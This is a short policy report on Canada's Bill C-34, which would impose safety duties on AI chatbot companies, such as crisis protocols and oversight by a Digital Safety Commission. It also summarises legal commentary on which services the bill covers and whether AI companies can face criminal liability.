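The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Parliament had not passed it by 29 September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

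According to Bruno, the bill would require chatbots to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help. Companies would also publish safety plans, with evidence that their measures work, and a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee them. He does not mention any duty to report a user to the police. The bill could therefore make a company's threshold for referring users to the police more visible while still letting the company set it.

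Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes had argued for regulating consumer chatbots in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, citing both Tumbler Ridge and the use of Grok to undress women in images. The bill defines chatbot services broadly. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the law firm Osler expects the definition to cover general assistants and chat features inside many other services, though probably not a company's internal assistant. The least certain part is a requirement that the system be able to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which a general chatbot could meet even if its makers never intended that use.

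The Canadian Press reports in *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) that Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. She has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to give prosecutors a clearer way to hold AI companies and their leaders accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that no change is needed. According to CityNews, he expects existing offences to give prosecutors adequate tools once the bill sets out what AI companies must do to prevent harmful conversations.
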